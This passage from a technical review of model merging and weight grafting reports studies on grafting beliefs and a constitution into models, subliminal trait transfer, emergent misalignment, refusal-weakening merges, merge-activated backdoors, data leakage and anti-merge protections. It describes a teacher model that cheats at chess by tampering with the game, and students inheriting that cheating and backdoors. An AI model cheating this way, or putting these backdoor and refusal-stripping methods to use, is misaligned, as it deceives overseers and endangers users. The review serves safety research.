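| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Strength of the habit | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Direct training and grafting both made the models treat the documents' names as real. Direct training also made them more likely to treat unrelated names as real. The directly trained Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, compared with 25 percent for the grafted models and 1 percent for the original.

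The graft changed behaviour less than direct training did, especially in Llama, where the habit's score rose by 15 points instead of 47, so some of the lower damage might come from the weaker effect. For a fairer comparison, Nutter and colleagues tested both methods with five false facts, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They took the directly trained models from the point in training where they believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted ones. In this test, grafting did less damage for a similar strength of belief. On tests of science, general knowledge, instruction-following and tool use, the directly trained models averaged 66.3, the grafted ones 78.1 and the original 78.9. Their decisiveness scores were 33.1, 60.1 and 65.3 respectively.

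The method also worked on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Belief in the documents' names rose from 12.6 to 75.8 with the graft and to 73.3 with direct training. Decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 63.4 with the graft and to 56.8 with direct training. In earlier trials, the belief did not take hold unless the adapter covered the model's expert sub-networks as well as its attention layers. This test involved one habit and one training run.

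Grafting is still an imperfect substitute for training on the documents before post-training. The researchers ran the full procedure on only one model, Qwen3-14B, with 200,000 post-training examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Averaged over two training runs, the model that received the documents early solved 92 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the grafted model solved 65 percent and the directly trained one 3 percent. The grafted model also refused 32 percent of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 7 percent for the model that received the documents early.

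### Reusing one adapter on later checkpoints

An adapter trained on a base model should fit every assistant built from that model. Nutter and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3, a 32-billion-weight model whose developer has published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. They trained one animal-welfare adapter before any post-training and added it to eight later checkpoints on two branches, one for ordinary assistants and one for models that reason at length. For comparison, they trained other adapters at later stages.

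Only the early adapter left the models' preferences intact. On the final ordinary assistant, decisiveness was 61.3 without an adapter, 63.4 with the early adapter, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the adapters trained later.

However, the early adapter also had much less of its intended effect. Belief in the documents' names rose only from 24.4 to 48.3 on that assistant, compared with 92.6 after direct training. On open questions judged by another model, none of the grafted assistant's answers showed the belief, compared with 90 percent after direct training. The habit transferred better, with a score of 42.4 against 57.0. One adapter can therefore serve a whole line of releases, but anyone relying on it has to check how much of the effect survives in each release.

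### Moving a constitution into a finished model

Some developers write a constitution, a document that sets out the values they want a model to have, and train the model on texts about it. Cho and colleagues did this in 2026 with Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights. Before post-training, they trained one copy on these texts mixed with general text, and a control copy on general text only. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

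Nutter and colleagues subtracted the control's weights from those of the constitutional model, using the checkpoints from before post-training, and added the difference to the control after its supervised fine-tuning:

θ_grafted = θ_control, after + (θ_constitution, before − θ_control, before)

They then ran a test in which a model working as an email agent could blackmail someone. The table shows how often each model did so in 400 runs after each post-training stage. The figures in the first row come from Cho and colleagues.

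| Stage | Control | Documents before post-training | Control with the graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Post-training removed most of the benefit of the constitutional documents. The graft avoided this because the researchers added it after post-training and did not train the grafted model further. Further training would probably remove some of the graft's benefit too.

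Other tests showed smaller effects. On three further measures of good behaviour, the grafted model averaged 98 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 94 for the model given the documents early and 93 for the control. It was no more honest than the control, lying on 22.7 percent of questions compared with 21.3 percent, though this test had only 75 questions. It also gave fictional names a 16.5 percent chance of being real, up from 8.9 percent. The near disappearance of blackmail is therefore a large effect in one scenario, but weaker evidence that a whole set of values moved.

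### Moving emergent misalignment

The arithmetic is the same whether the added values are good or bad. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. To test whether emergent misalignment can be grafted, Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on the Qwen3-14B base model with conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice, then added them to the finished assistant. They asked eight harmless questions 100 times each, repeated the experiment with three training runs, and used GPT-4o to identify answers that were misaligned but still coherent.

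Training the assistant directly on the same medical data made 15.0 percent of its answers misaligned, and training it on the same financial data made 17.0 percent misaligned. At normal strength, the grafts had almost no effect, with misalignment rates of 0.13 percent for the medical graft and 0 percent for the financial one. Multiplying the medical update by 3 raised the rate to 15.8 percent, and multiplying the financial update by 2.5 raised it to 12.2 percent. The grafted models remained largely coherent at these strengths, whereas strengthening the directly trained medical adapter by only a quarter reduced the model's coherence to below 80 percent.

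Three times as many passes through the data still produced no misalignment at normal strength, so the researchers ruled out too little training as the cause. They suspect a mismatch, because they trained the adapter on the base weights but used it on the post-trained weights. In their experiments, only adapters trained on conversations needed the extra strength.

A harmful adapter can pass a safety test at its normal strength, and a user can then triple that strength by changing one number. Anyone who tests adapters before sharing them would therefore have to test them at a range of strengths.

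Nutter and colleagues have not tried combining several such adapters. They also doubt that grafting suits training that requires the model to already show a behaviour. For example, an adapter meant to stop a model from cheating can't learn much if it is trained on a base model that doesn't yet cheat.

### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass between models without anyone moving weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

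1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the owl much more often than before.

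*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not pass between different base models in that study, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it vanished when all the student's weights were trained instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt, but only 1 percent when the prompt called it Qwen.

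In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that subliminal learning is not just an artifact of narrow adapters. They trained students on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. Students trained with the narrowest possible adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent after full fine-tuning. With far more lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference. They hypothesise that restricting the update favours simpler solutions, which express the hidden preference more strongly. Narrow adapters are a popular way to fine-tune with less compute, so many students are trained in the way that leaves them most open to this effect.

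### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single training step. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared starting point, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights by

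ηJᵀJδ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by the teacher's, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

The student's step can't go against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the researchers use. It goes at least partly in the same direction, unless the teacher's outputs contain no information about that change. If the teacher's change was a small step towards some trait, the student's step leads towards that trait too.

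Suppose a model has two weights and one output, J is (1, 2), and the teacher's weights have changed by (0.4, 0.1). The output has then changed by 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. With η = 1, the student's weights change by (0.6, 1.2). This overshoots the teacher's change but is partly in the same direction, because the dot product of the two changes is positive (0.6 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.36). A student with different starting weights is not guaranteed to move in the teacher's direction, because the difference between its outputs and the teacher's reflects all the differences between the two models.

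*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first training step near the shared starting weights. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the teacher may have moved far from those weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

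Over 100 repetitions, the student then read an average of 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, although it had never trained on one. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small part along that direction added up over the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part from every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same kind of experiment, the student learned to read digits only if it shared the teacher's starting weights.

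In language models, the effect seems to work through the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. Students learn a similar vector, and cancelling the change along it removed more than half of the acquired preference. These vectors are specific to a model. A vector from a Qwen or OLMo model helped that model predict number lists it had written under the same instruction, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. A student from another family is therefore unlikely to learn the trait from such lists.

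### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A simple instruction can give a model a harmless trait such as a taste for owls. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated training data. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher. None of the instructions they tried raised the original model's accuracy above 29.8 percent, and the best single steering vector raised it to 48.8 percent.

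A backdoor also passed from teacher models to students trained only on the teachers' number lists. The teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. On average, the students did so for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and for none of those with male names or no names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

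The backdoor and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which outsiders usually can't see. The backdoor also passed through the written numbers alone, but this took 50 times as many lists and reached at most 17 percent. These experiments show that such transfer is possible, but no one knows how often it happens when companies train models on one another's text.

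*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that student models sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could miss these preferences.

### Transfer without shared ancestry

When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, its accuracy stayed at about 9 percent. Most attempts with number lists have also failed, but there were exceptions in 2026. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reported the most thorough one in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability had risen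 in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

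Shared ancestry is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a large difference. Starting from the same random weights also helped, though that is not enough for merging. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came only after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

The advantage of shared ancestry largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which explains much of the transfer. When students learned from only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names removed almost all of the transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

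Ordinary text can carry such traces too. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a strong liking for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and researchers remove every answer that mentions that thing. The liking can still pass to unrelated models trained on the remaining answers. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle signs of the liking in the filtered text that human readers and language models can often spot.

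A developer who trains a model on another model's output can lower the risk of passing on unwanted traits by choosing a teacher built on a different base model, and better filters may catch those that come through in ordinary text. When the teacher and student are fine-tunes of the same base model, as is common among open-weight models, filtering doesn't help much, and the developer has to examine the teacher itself or test the student for unintended traits.

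## What merging does to safety training and hidden backdoors

An assistant refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and that training updates the model's weights, as any other training does. A merge adds further updates to the same weights, so it can unintentionally weaken refusals. It can also bring in a backdoor from one of the source models, or help outsiders extract private text from another source model's training data. But developers can also use merging to restore refusals that fine-tuning has damaged.

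### How a merge weakens refusals

One way merging can weaken safety training is by diluting it. Averaging an assistant with its own base model halves every change from post-training, including those that taught it to refuse. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests of such mixtures for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed (60 to 62 percent for Qwen), so the mixtures lost restraint without gaining knowledge. The paper argues that this creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That is a fair point about misuse by outsiders, but a company that offers the mixture to customers is still offering a less safe product.

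The other cause is overlap between an update and safety training. Suppose a model has three weights and safety training changed only the first. An update's overlap is then the share of its squared length that comes from the first weight. A mathematics update of (0.01, 0.3, 0.1) has an overlap of 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.001, and hardly affects refusals. An update of (−0.3, 0.03, 0.0) has an overlap of 0.99, and adding it may undo the safety training.

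In real models, refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the weights. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the main safety direction in each layer of the Qwen2.5-7B assistant. Removing these directions raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 20 to 64 percent, but lowered its scores in mathematics and general knowledge by only 1 point each. A merge can therefore badly damage refusals while barely changing scores on ordinary benchmarks.

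### A study of 120 merges

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging models fine-tuned for particular skills into a safety-trained model made it less safe, as judged by a classifier that read its answers to a fixed set of prompts. To counter this, they generated safety examples and used them to optimise each merge.

In August 2026, Ma and colleagues published a more controlled experiment. They merged each of three assistants (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) separately with two updates, one from harmless mathematics training and the other from a public fine-tune whose maker had removed its refusals. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merged models. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was. This rule matched the researchers' own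 judgement on 84 of 100 sampled answers.

The table gives the percentage of requests that the models answered harmfully, averaged over the four methods:

| Model and update | Before merging | Coefficient 0.2 | Coefficient 0.6 | Coefficient 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 20 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen, no refusals | 20 | 26 | 47 | 61 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama, no refusals | 17 | 19 | 30 | 54 |
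| Mistral, mathematics | 48 | 51 | 65 | 65 |
| Mistral, no refusals | 48 | 51 | 60 | 64 |

The mathematics update did not make Qwen or Llama more compliant at any strength, and their apparent improvement in safety is largely a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. The other update steadily raised compliance in both models. Either update made Mistral, which started with weak safety training, more compliant.

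At any given coefficient, the four methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so the choice of update mattered far more than the choice of method. But each merge added only one update, which makes weighted averaging and task arithmetic the same formula and leaves TIES with no conflicting signs to resolve. The methods may differ more when merging several fine-tunes.

Overlap with the safety directions explains part of this pattern. The mathematics updates had an overlap of about 0.001, and those from models without refusals had an overlap of 0.99. The second figure is partly circular, because Ma and colleagues estimated the safety directions from models whose refusals had been removed with the same recipe. A low overlap also doesn't show that an update is safe to add. An update from training on general instructions had an overlap of only 0.034, yet it raised Qwen's compliance from 20 to 28 percent.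 Another, from a fine-tune that had lost its refusals through further training, had an overlap of 0.001 and raised compliance to 47 percent.

Tests with fixed prompts can also overstate safety, because models that refuse those prompts equally often may differ widely in how well they resist someone trying to get around their refusals.

### Whether backdoors survive a merge

A backdoor is part of a weight update too, so averaging a backdoored model with others should dilute it. Arora, He and colleagues proposed this as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). They fine-tuned five copies of BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and gave each copy a different backdoor, whose trigger made it call positive reviews negative. Before merging, the triggers worked 82 to 100 percent of the time. Averaging each copy with one clean model cut this to between 35 and 66 percent. Averaging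 all five with the clean model cut it to between 4 and 48 percent, without lowering accuracy on ordinary reviews.

Little was left of the backdoors in that last merge, because each was in only one of the six models and averaging kept just a sixth of it. Even the clean model got 4 to 41 percent of the same altered reviews wrong, presumably because some triggers change the wording enough to confuse any model.

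But dilution doesn't always work. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a merge of a clean fine-tune and a backdoored one in which the trigger still worked 83 percent of the time.

Whether a backdoor survives merging depends largely on whether the attacker planned for a merge. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one with a backdoor that made it reply with a fixed word. An ordinary backdoor worked every time before the merge and never afterwards, with all four merging methods they used. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92 to 100 percent of the time, even though the design assumed no knowledge of the other models or the merging method. On ordinary inputs, the merged model's accuracy stayed within 3.4 points of a clean merge, so users would have had little reason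 to suspect it. Three existing defences failed to stop the backdoor.

### A backdoor that appears only after merging

All the backdoors described so far work in the contributed model itself, where a careful user might find them before merging. Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (October 2026) that a backdoor can instead stay inactive until the model is merged. Their model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. Once someone merges it with ordinary related models, the trigger makes the merged model answer those requests.

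They tested this on three models, using 120 harmful requests. They merged the contributed model with one or two public specialist models that had the same ancestor, using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. They also ran BEAT, a program for detecting requests that contain a trigger. A BEAT score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
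| Harmful answers, contributed model with trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, merged model without trigger | 8–18% | 3–4% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, merged model with trigger | 91–94% | 86–89% | 93–96% |
| BEAT score, contributed model | 50 | 57 | 51 |
| BEAT score, merged model | 94 | 96 | 100 |

Chen and colleagues identified harmful answers by keywords, so the exact rates may be somewhat off. But the contrast is far too large to come from that error, since merges without the attack answered at most 7 percent of the requests with the trigger. The contributed model's weights lie just inside the region where the model refuses, and merging pushes them out of it. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model so close to the region's edge.

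The attacker in this experiment controls only one model. An earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, also hid a backdoor in harmless-looking models, but the attacker had to control every model in the merge.

A developer may be able to remove a backdoor after merging. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, treat the merged update as a useful part plus a backdoor part. They train a further update, τ_anti, to resist backdoors, and mix it with the merged update, τ_merged:

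θ = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The defender needs some sample data but doesn't have to know the trigger or which model had the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues report that the correction strongly suppressed backdoors in image models, with full fine-tuning and with adapters, while preserving performance on ordinary inputs. These results don't show whether it would work on language models or on backdoors that appear only after merging.

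### Leaks of private data

People often merge models because they can't share the data the models were trained on. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on its records and then merge it with a specialist mathematics model from a public site. But a model can memorise parts of its training data, and merging it with a malicious model can make those parts easier to extract.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, tested this with four models of 2 to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on a private collection, such as company emails or court cases, and merged it with a model that looked like an ordinary specialist but could also draw out private text. The attacker could only question the merged chatbot and read its answers. The researchers measured how often it revealed personal details, such as names, that they had masked in the text, and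 how well it revealed whether a given text had been in the training data.

On average, leakage of personal details rose by 3.9 percent and leakage about the presence of a text by 17.4 percent. The increase was larger for the emails. Before the merge, the best of three extraction methods recovered 11 to 20 percent of the personal details, depending on the model. After it, the attacker's special questions recovered 20 to 32 percent. A standard method, which gives the model the beginning of a passage to continue, recovered less after the merge (11 percent, down from 17, for the Llama model), so a developer who used only that method would have concluded that merging made the model more private.

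Differential privacy offers stronger protection by guaranteeing a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the released weights. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) points out that sharing weights instead of data gives no such guarantee, because the weights come from the data. A developer can fine-tune each model with differential privacy before merging, but models trained this way merge less well.

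A merged model also doesn't automatically have the privacy guarantee of its most private source. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) considers a program that merges two models using only their weights, without knowing how each was trained. Under mild assumptions about the program, the paper proves that it can guarantee privacy only if its output depends almost entirely on the more private model. If the program uses much of the other model, its output can also pass on what that model reveals.

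### Using merging to restore safety

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, and merging can repair some of this damage. RESTA, a method that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria introduced in 2024, represents unsafe behaviour as a task vector and subtracts it from the fine-tuned model. This subtraction changes the whole model, so it can also remove much of the skill gained from fine-tuning.

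Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only some layers. They subtract the base model's weights from the assistant's and use the difference to represent safety training. In each layer, a program measures how far the fine-tuning update departs from the directions of that difference. If it departs too far, the program mixes it with the update from an adapter trained on safe answers:

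new update = α × fine-tuning update + (1 − α) × safety update

With α at 0.7, for example, the layer keeps 70 percent of its fine-tuning update. Djuhera and colleagues compared this method with RESTA and with the simpler approach of adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of dangerous requests:

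| Model and measure | Original assistant | Fine-tuned | Safety examples added | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B: medical accuracy | 55.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 57.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2 7B: harmful answers | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: mathematics accuracy | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B: harmful answers | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
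| Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics accuracy | 54.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: harmful answers | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 10.1 |

RESTA removed most of what the models had learned. Llama-2 kept only 1.9 of the 17.4 points it had gained on medical questions. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the new skill, and the merged Llama-3.1 and Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers than the original assistants. The merge runs on an ordinary processor. The developer also has to train the safety adapter, but this takes at most 2,500 examples, and the same adapter works for every later task. Djuhera and colleagues chose the threshold for changing a layer by comparing results on these same tests, so SafeMERGE may do somewhat worse on new ones.

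Mathematics training raised Llama-3.1's harmful answers from 11.3 to 28.3 percent in the study by Djuhera and colleagues, but the mathematics update tested by Ma and colleagues did not make the same assistant more compliant. The two studies used different training data, requests and scoring. Djuhera and colleagues relied on a single classifier, Llama Guard, which Ma and colleagues found to flag too many answers. An update's subject alone is not enough to predict how it will affect refusals.

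SubSafe-Merge, the repair that Ma and colleagues propose, removes the part of an update that overlaps with safety training before adding the update. In the example with three weights, it turns (−0.3, 0.03, 0.0) into (0.0, 0.03, 0.0). It needs no training or harmful examples, only a public copy of the assistant without refusals. At a coefficient of 0.6, it lowered Qwen's compliance after the update without refusals from 46 to 18 percent, slightly below the original level, and left its mathematics score at 80 percent.

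The method works only to the extent that the overlap reveals the problem. It lowered compliance from 62 to 42 percent for a donor with an overlap of 0.32, but only from 47 to 45 percent for the fine-tune with an overlap of 0.001. Mistral's compliance returned to its original 48 percent, because the method can undo the damage from a merge but can't supply safety training that the model never had.

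### What to test after a merge

A developer can't infer a merged model's safety from tests of its sources. Chen and colleagues' models passed safety tests individually but failed after being merged, and Yuan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor worked in its source model but disappeared after the merge. The developer has to test the exact merge they plan to use, because a different coefficient can change the result. For the update without refusals, Qwen's compliance ranged from 26 to 61 percent depending on the coefficient.

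Tests of a merged model's safety should start with harmful requests. Song and Zheng recommend adding adversarial testing, in which people or programs search for ways past the model's refusals, and checking whether its safety is consistent across levels of capability. The tests should also include harmless questions, because a single update can carry emergent misalignment.

A merged model may give few harmful answers only because the merge has damaged it so much that it can't give a useful answer to anything. Ma and colleagues therefore report a mathematics score beside their safety results. A merged model may also refuse too many requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that standard merging methods don't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, so developers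 need to measure how well a model does each.

Backdoors are harder to test for, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. BEAT detected the trigger in Chen and colleagues' merged models, but it examines individual requests, so an operator would have to keep it running while the model is in use, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Choosing source models from trusted developers lowers the risk but removes much of merging's appeal. If any source model has learned from private data, the developer also needs to try several extraction methods on the merged model, since a single one can give false reassurance.

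Few hobbyists are likely to do all this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 published merged descendants, and anyone can make another in minutes. Each new combination or coefficient needs new tests, which take far longer than the merge itself.

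## Attempts to make released weights unmergeable

A developer who releases a model cannot control what other people merge it with. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to change this by altering the released weights so that the model works normally on its own but fails when someone merges it with a related model.

The usual motive for making weights unmergeable is commercial. A company might publish a specialist model under a licence that forbids commercial use, and a competitor could still merge it into a product within seconds. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) calls such a competitor a free-rider and counts nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Earlier work, such as *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), examined whether watermarks and fingerprints survive merging. These may help an owner detect a merge but can't prevent one. *Making Models Unmergeable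 via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety motive, because merging can get around a model's safety training.

Most of this research assumes that the opponent is a free-rider who has the public base model, a fine-tuned version of it and the protected model, but too little computing power for much further training.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

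The first methods use the symmetries of attention layers. If a developer multiplies the query matrix by an invertible matrix A and the key matrix by the transpose of A's inverse, the two changes cancel and the model's output stays the same.

Suppose Q and K are single numbers, 2 and 3, with a product of 6. If A is 5, the developer releases 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. A free-rider's related model has 2.1 and 3.1, with a product of 6.51. Averaging it with the original model would give 2.05 and 3.05, with a product of 6.25, between those of the two models. Averaging it with the protected model gives 6.05 and 1.85, with a product of 11.19, far from that of either model.

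PaRaMS, the method of Wei and colleagues, scales each coordinate of an attention head by its own random factor, and treats the value and output matrices the same way. It also reorders the hidden units of the feed-forward layers to take the model as far as possible from its base, using the same kind of algorithm that *Git Re-Basin* uses to bring two models as close together as possible. When Wei and colleagues merged pairs of image classifiers in which one model was protected, accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points on both models' tasks. With Llama 2, accuracy at recognising emotions in text was 97.6 percent after an ordinary merge and 21.4 percent after a protected one.

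MergeLock leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged and alters attention more than PaRaMS does. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds each matrix A from a random matrix, a reordering and a set of scale factors. In one image model, fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3. The developer can keep the matrices as a secret key and share them with anyone allowed to merge the model.

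*Do Not Merge My Model!* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents MergeBarrier, which chooses A to damage merges as much as possible. Reversing the sign of every number in Q and K leaves their product unchanged, and averaging the reversed matrices with those of an unmodified related model gives matrices close to zero. But anyone could guess this and undo it, so MergeBarrier reverses only the strongest directions. In the feed-forward layers, it replaces the function between the two matrices with a polynomial approximation and stores the polynomial's coefficients instead of the second matrix.

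The approximation changes the model slightly, and the new layers need more computation. WizardMath, a mathematics model with 13 billion weights, solved 58.8 percent of the GSM8K problems without the protection and 57.9 percent with it. When Li and colleagues merged WizardMath with a general assistant by task arithmetic, the merged model solved 62.2 percent of the problems if WizardMath was unprotected and none if it was protected.

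Llama, Qwen and many other language models use rotary position encoding, which rules out most choices of A for Q and K. Developers can still disguise the value and output matrices freely.

### Building the protection in during training

Other methods change what the model learns. MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to spread the new skill over many small changes. In the second, a program finds the tenth of the layers that matter most and leaves them alone. In the other layers it selects the most important tenth of the weights and subtracts their share of the task vector:

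θ_released = θ₁ − βMτ

M is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all others. Chen and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, so this step returns about 9 percent of the weights to their base values. The model can still do its task with the many small changes that remain, but a merge dilutes or discards them.

On eight image tasks, MergeGuard lowered the average accuracy of merged models from 84.5 to 40.3 percent, below the base model's 65.1. The protected models themselves lost 1.8 points on average, and more than 4 on two of the tasks. Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to get around the protection, which raised the merged models' accuracy to 64.6 and 51.8 percent. A protected Gemma 2 language model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.6 to 1.5 percent after merging.

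Chen and colleagues report that MergeGuard damages merges more than PaRaMS does, but a later study found PaRaMS much more damaging than they did. They measured an average merged accuracy of about 63 percent under PaRaMS, while the later study measured 6 percent with the same architecture, tasks and merging formula. The two studies agree to within 0.2 points on unprotected merges, so they probably implemented PaRaMS differently.

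Jang and colleagues take another approach in TRAP², which makes an update work only at full strength. Let L(s) be the loss when the update has strength s. At each training step, a program picks a random strength other than 1 and adjusts the update to reduce

L(1) − (λ/s) × L(s)

The first term keeps the model accurate at full strength. The second rewards a high loss at the other strength, and λ sets the weight of this second term. Averaging four models cuts each update to a quarter of its strength, where a TRAP² update is trained to fail. In principle, a free-rider could avoid this by adding the protected update at full strength, although the other updates in the merge would still interfere with it. The protection may also inconvenience a legitimate user who wants to slightly reduce an adapter's strength.

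TRAP² doesn't depend on attention layers, so it also works for other kinds of network, and it can protect an adapter released on its own. MergeLock can't protect an adapter this way, because the base weights contain nothing to cancel its changes to the adapter. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters alone, their accuracy fell to between 4 and 6 percent even without a merge. Adapters trained with TRAP² averaged 88.13 percent on eight image tasks, compared with 88.12 percent for ordinary adapters.

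### How far an attacker can undo the protection

Early tests suggested that PaRaMS was easy to reverse. In one test by Wei and colleagues, a free-rider who knew the method raised the merged score from 7.1 to 80.3 percent, close to the 84.1 percent of an unprotected merge. They then also set a random 10 percent of the weights to zero, which lowered the protected model's score by about 1 point and limited the recovered score to 64.4 percent. Wang and colleagues also undid PaRaMS almost completely, but the alignment method they tried on MergeLock recovered very little, and they concluded that MergeLock was secure against attacks that require few resources.

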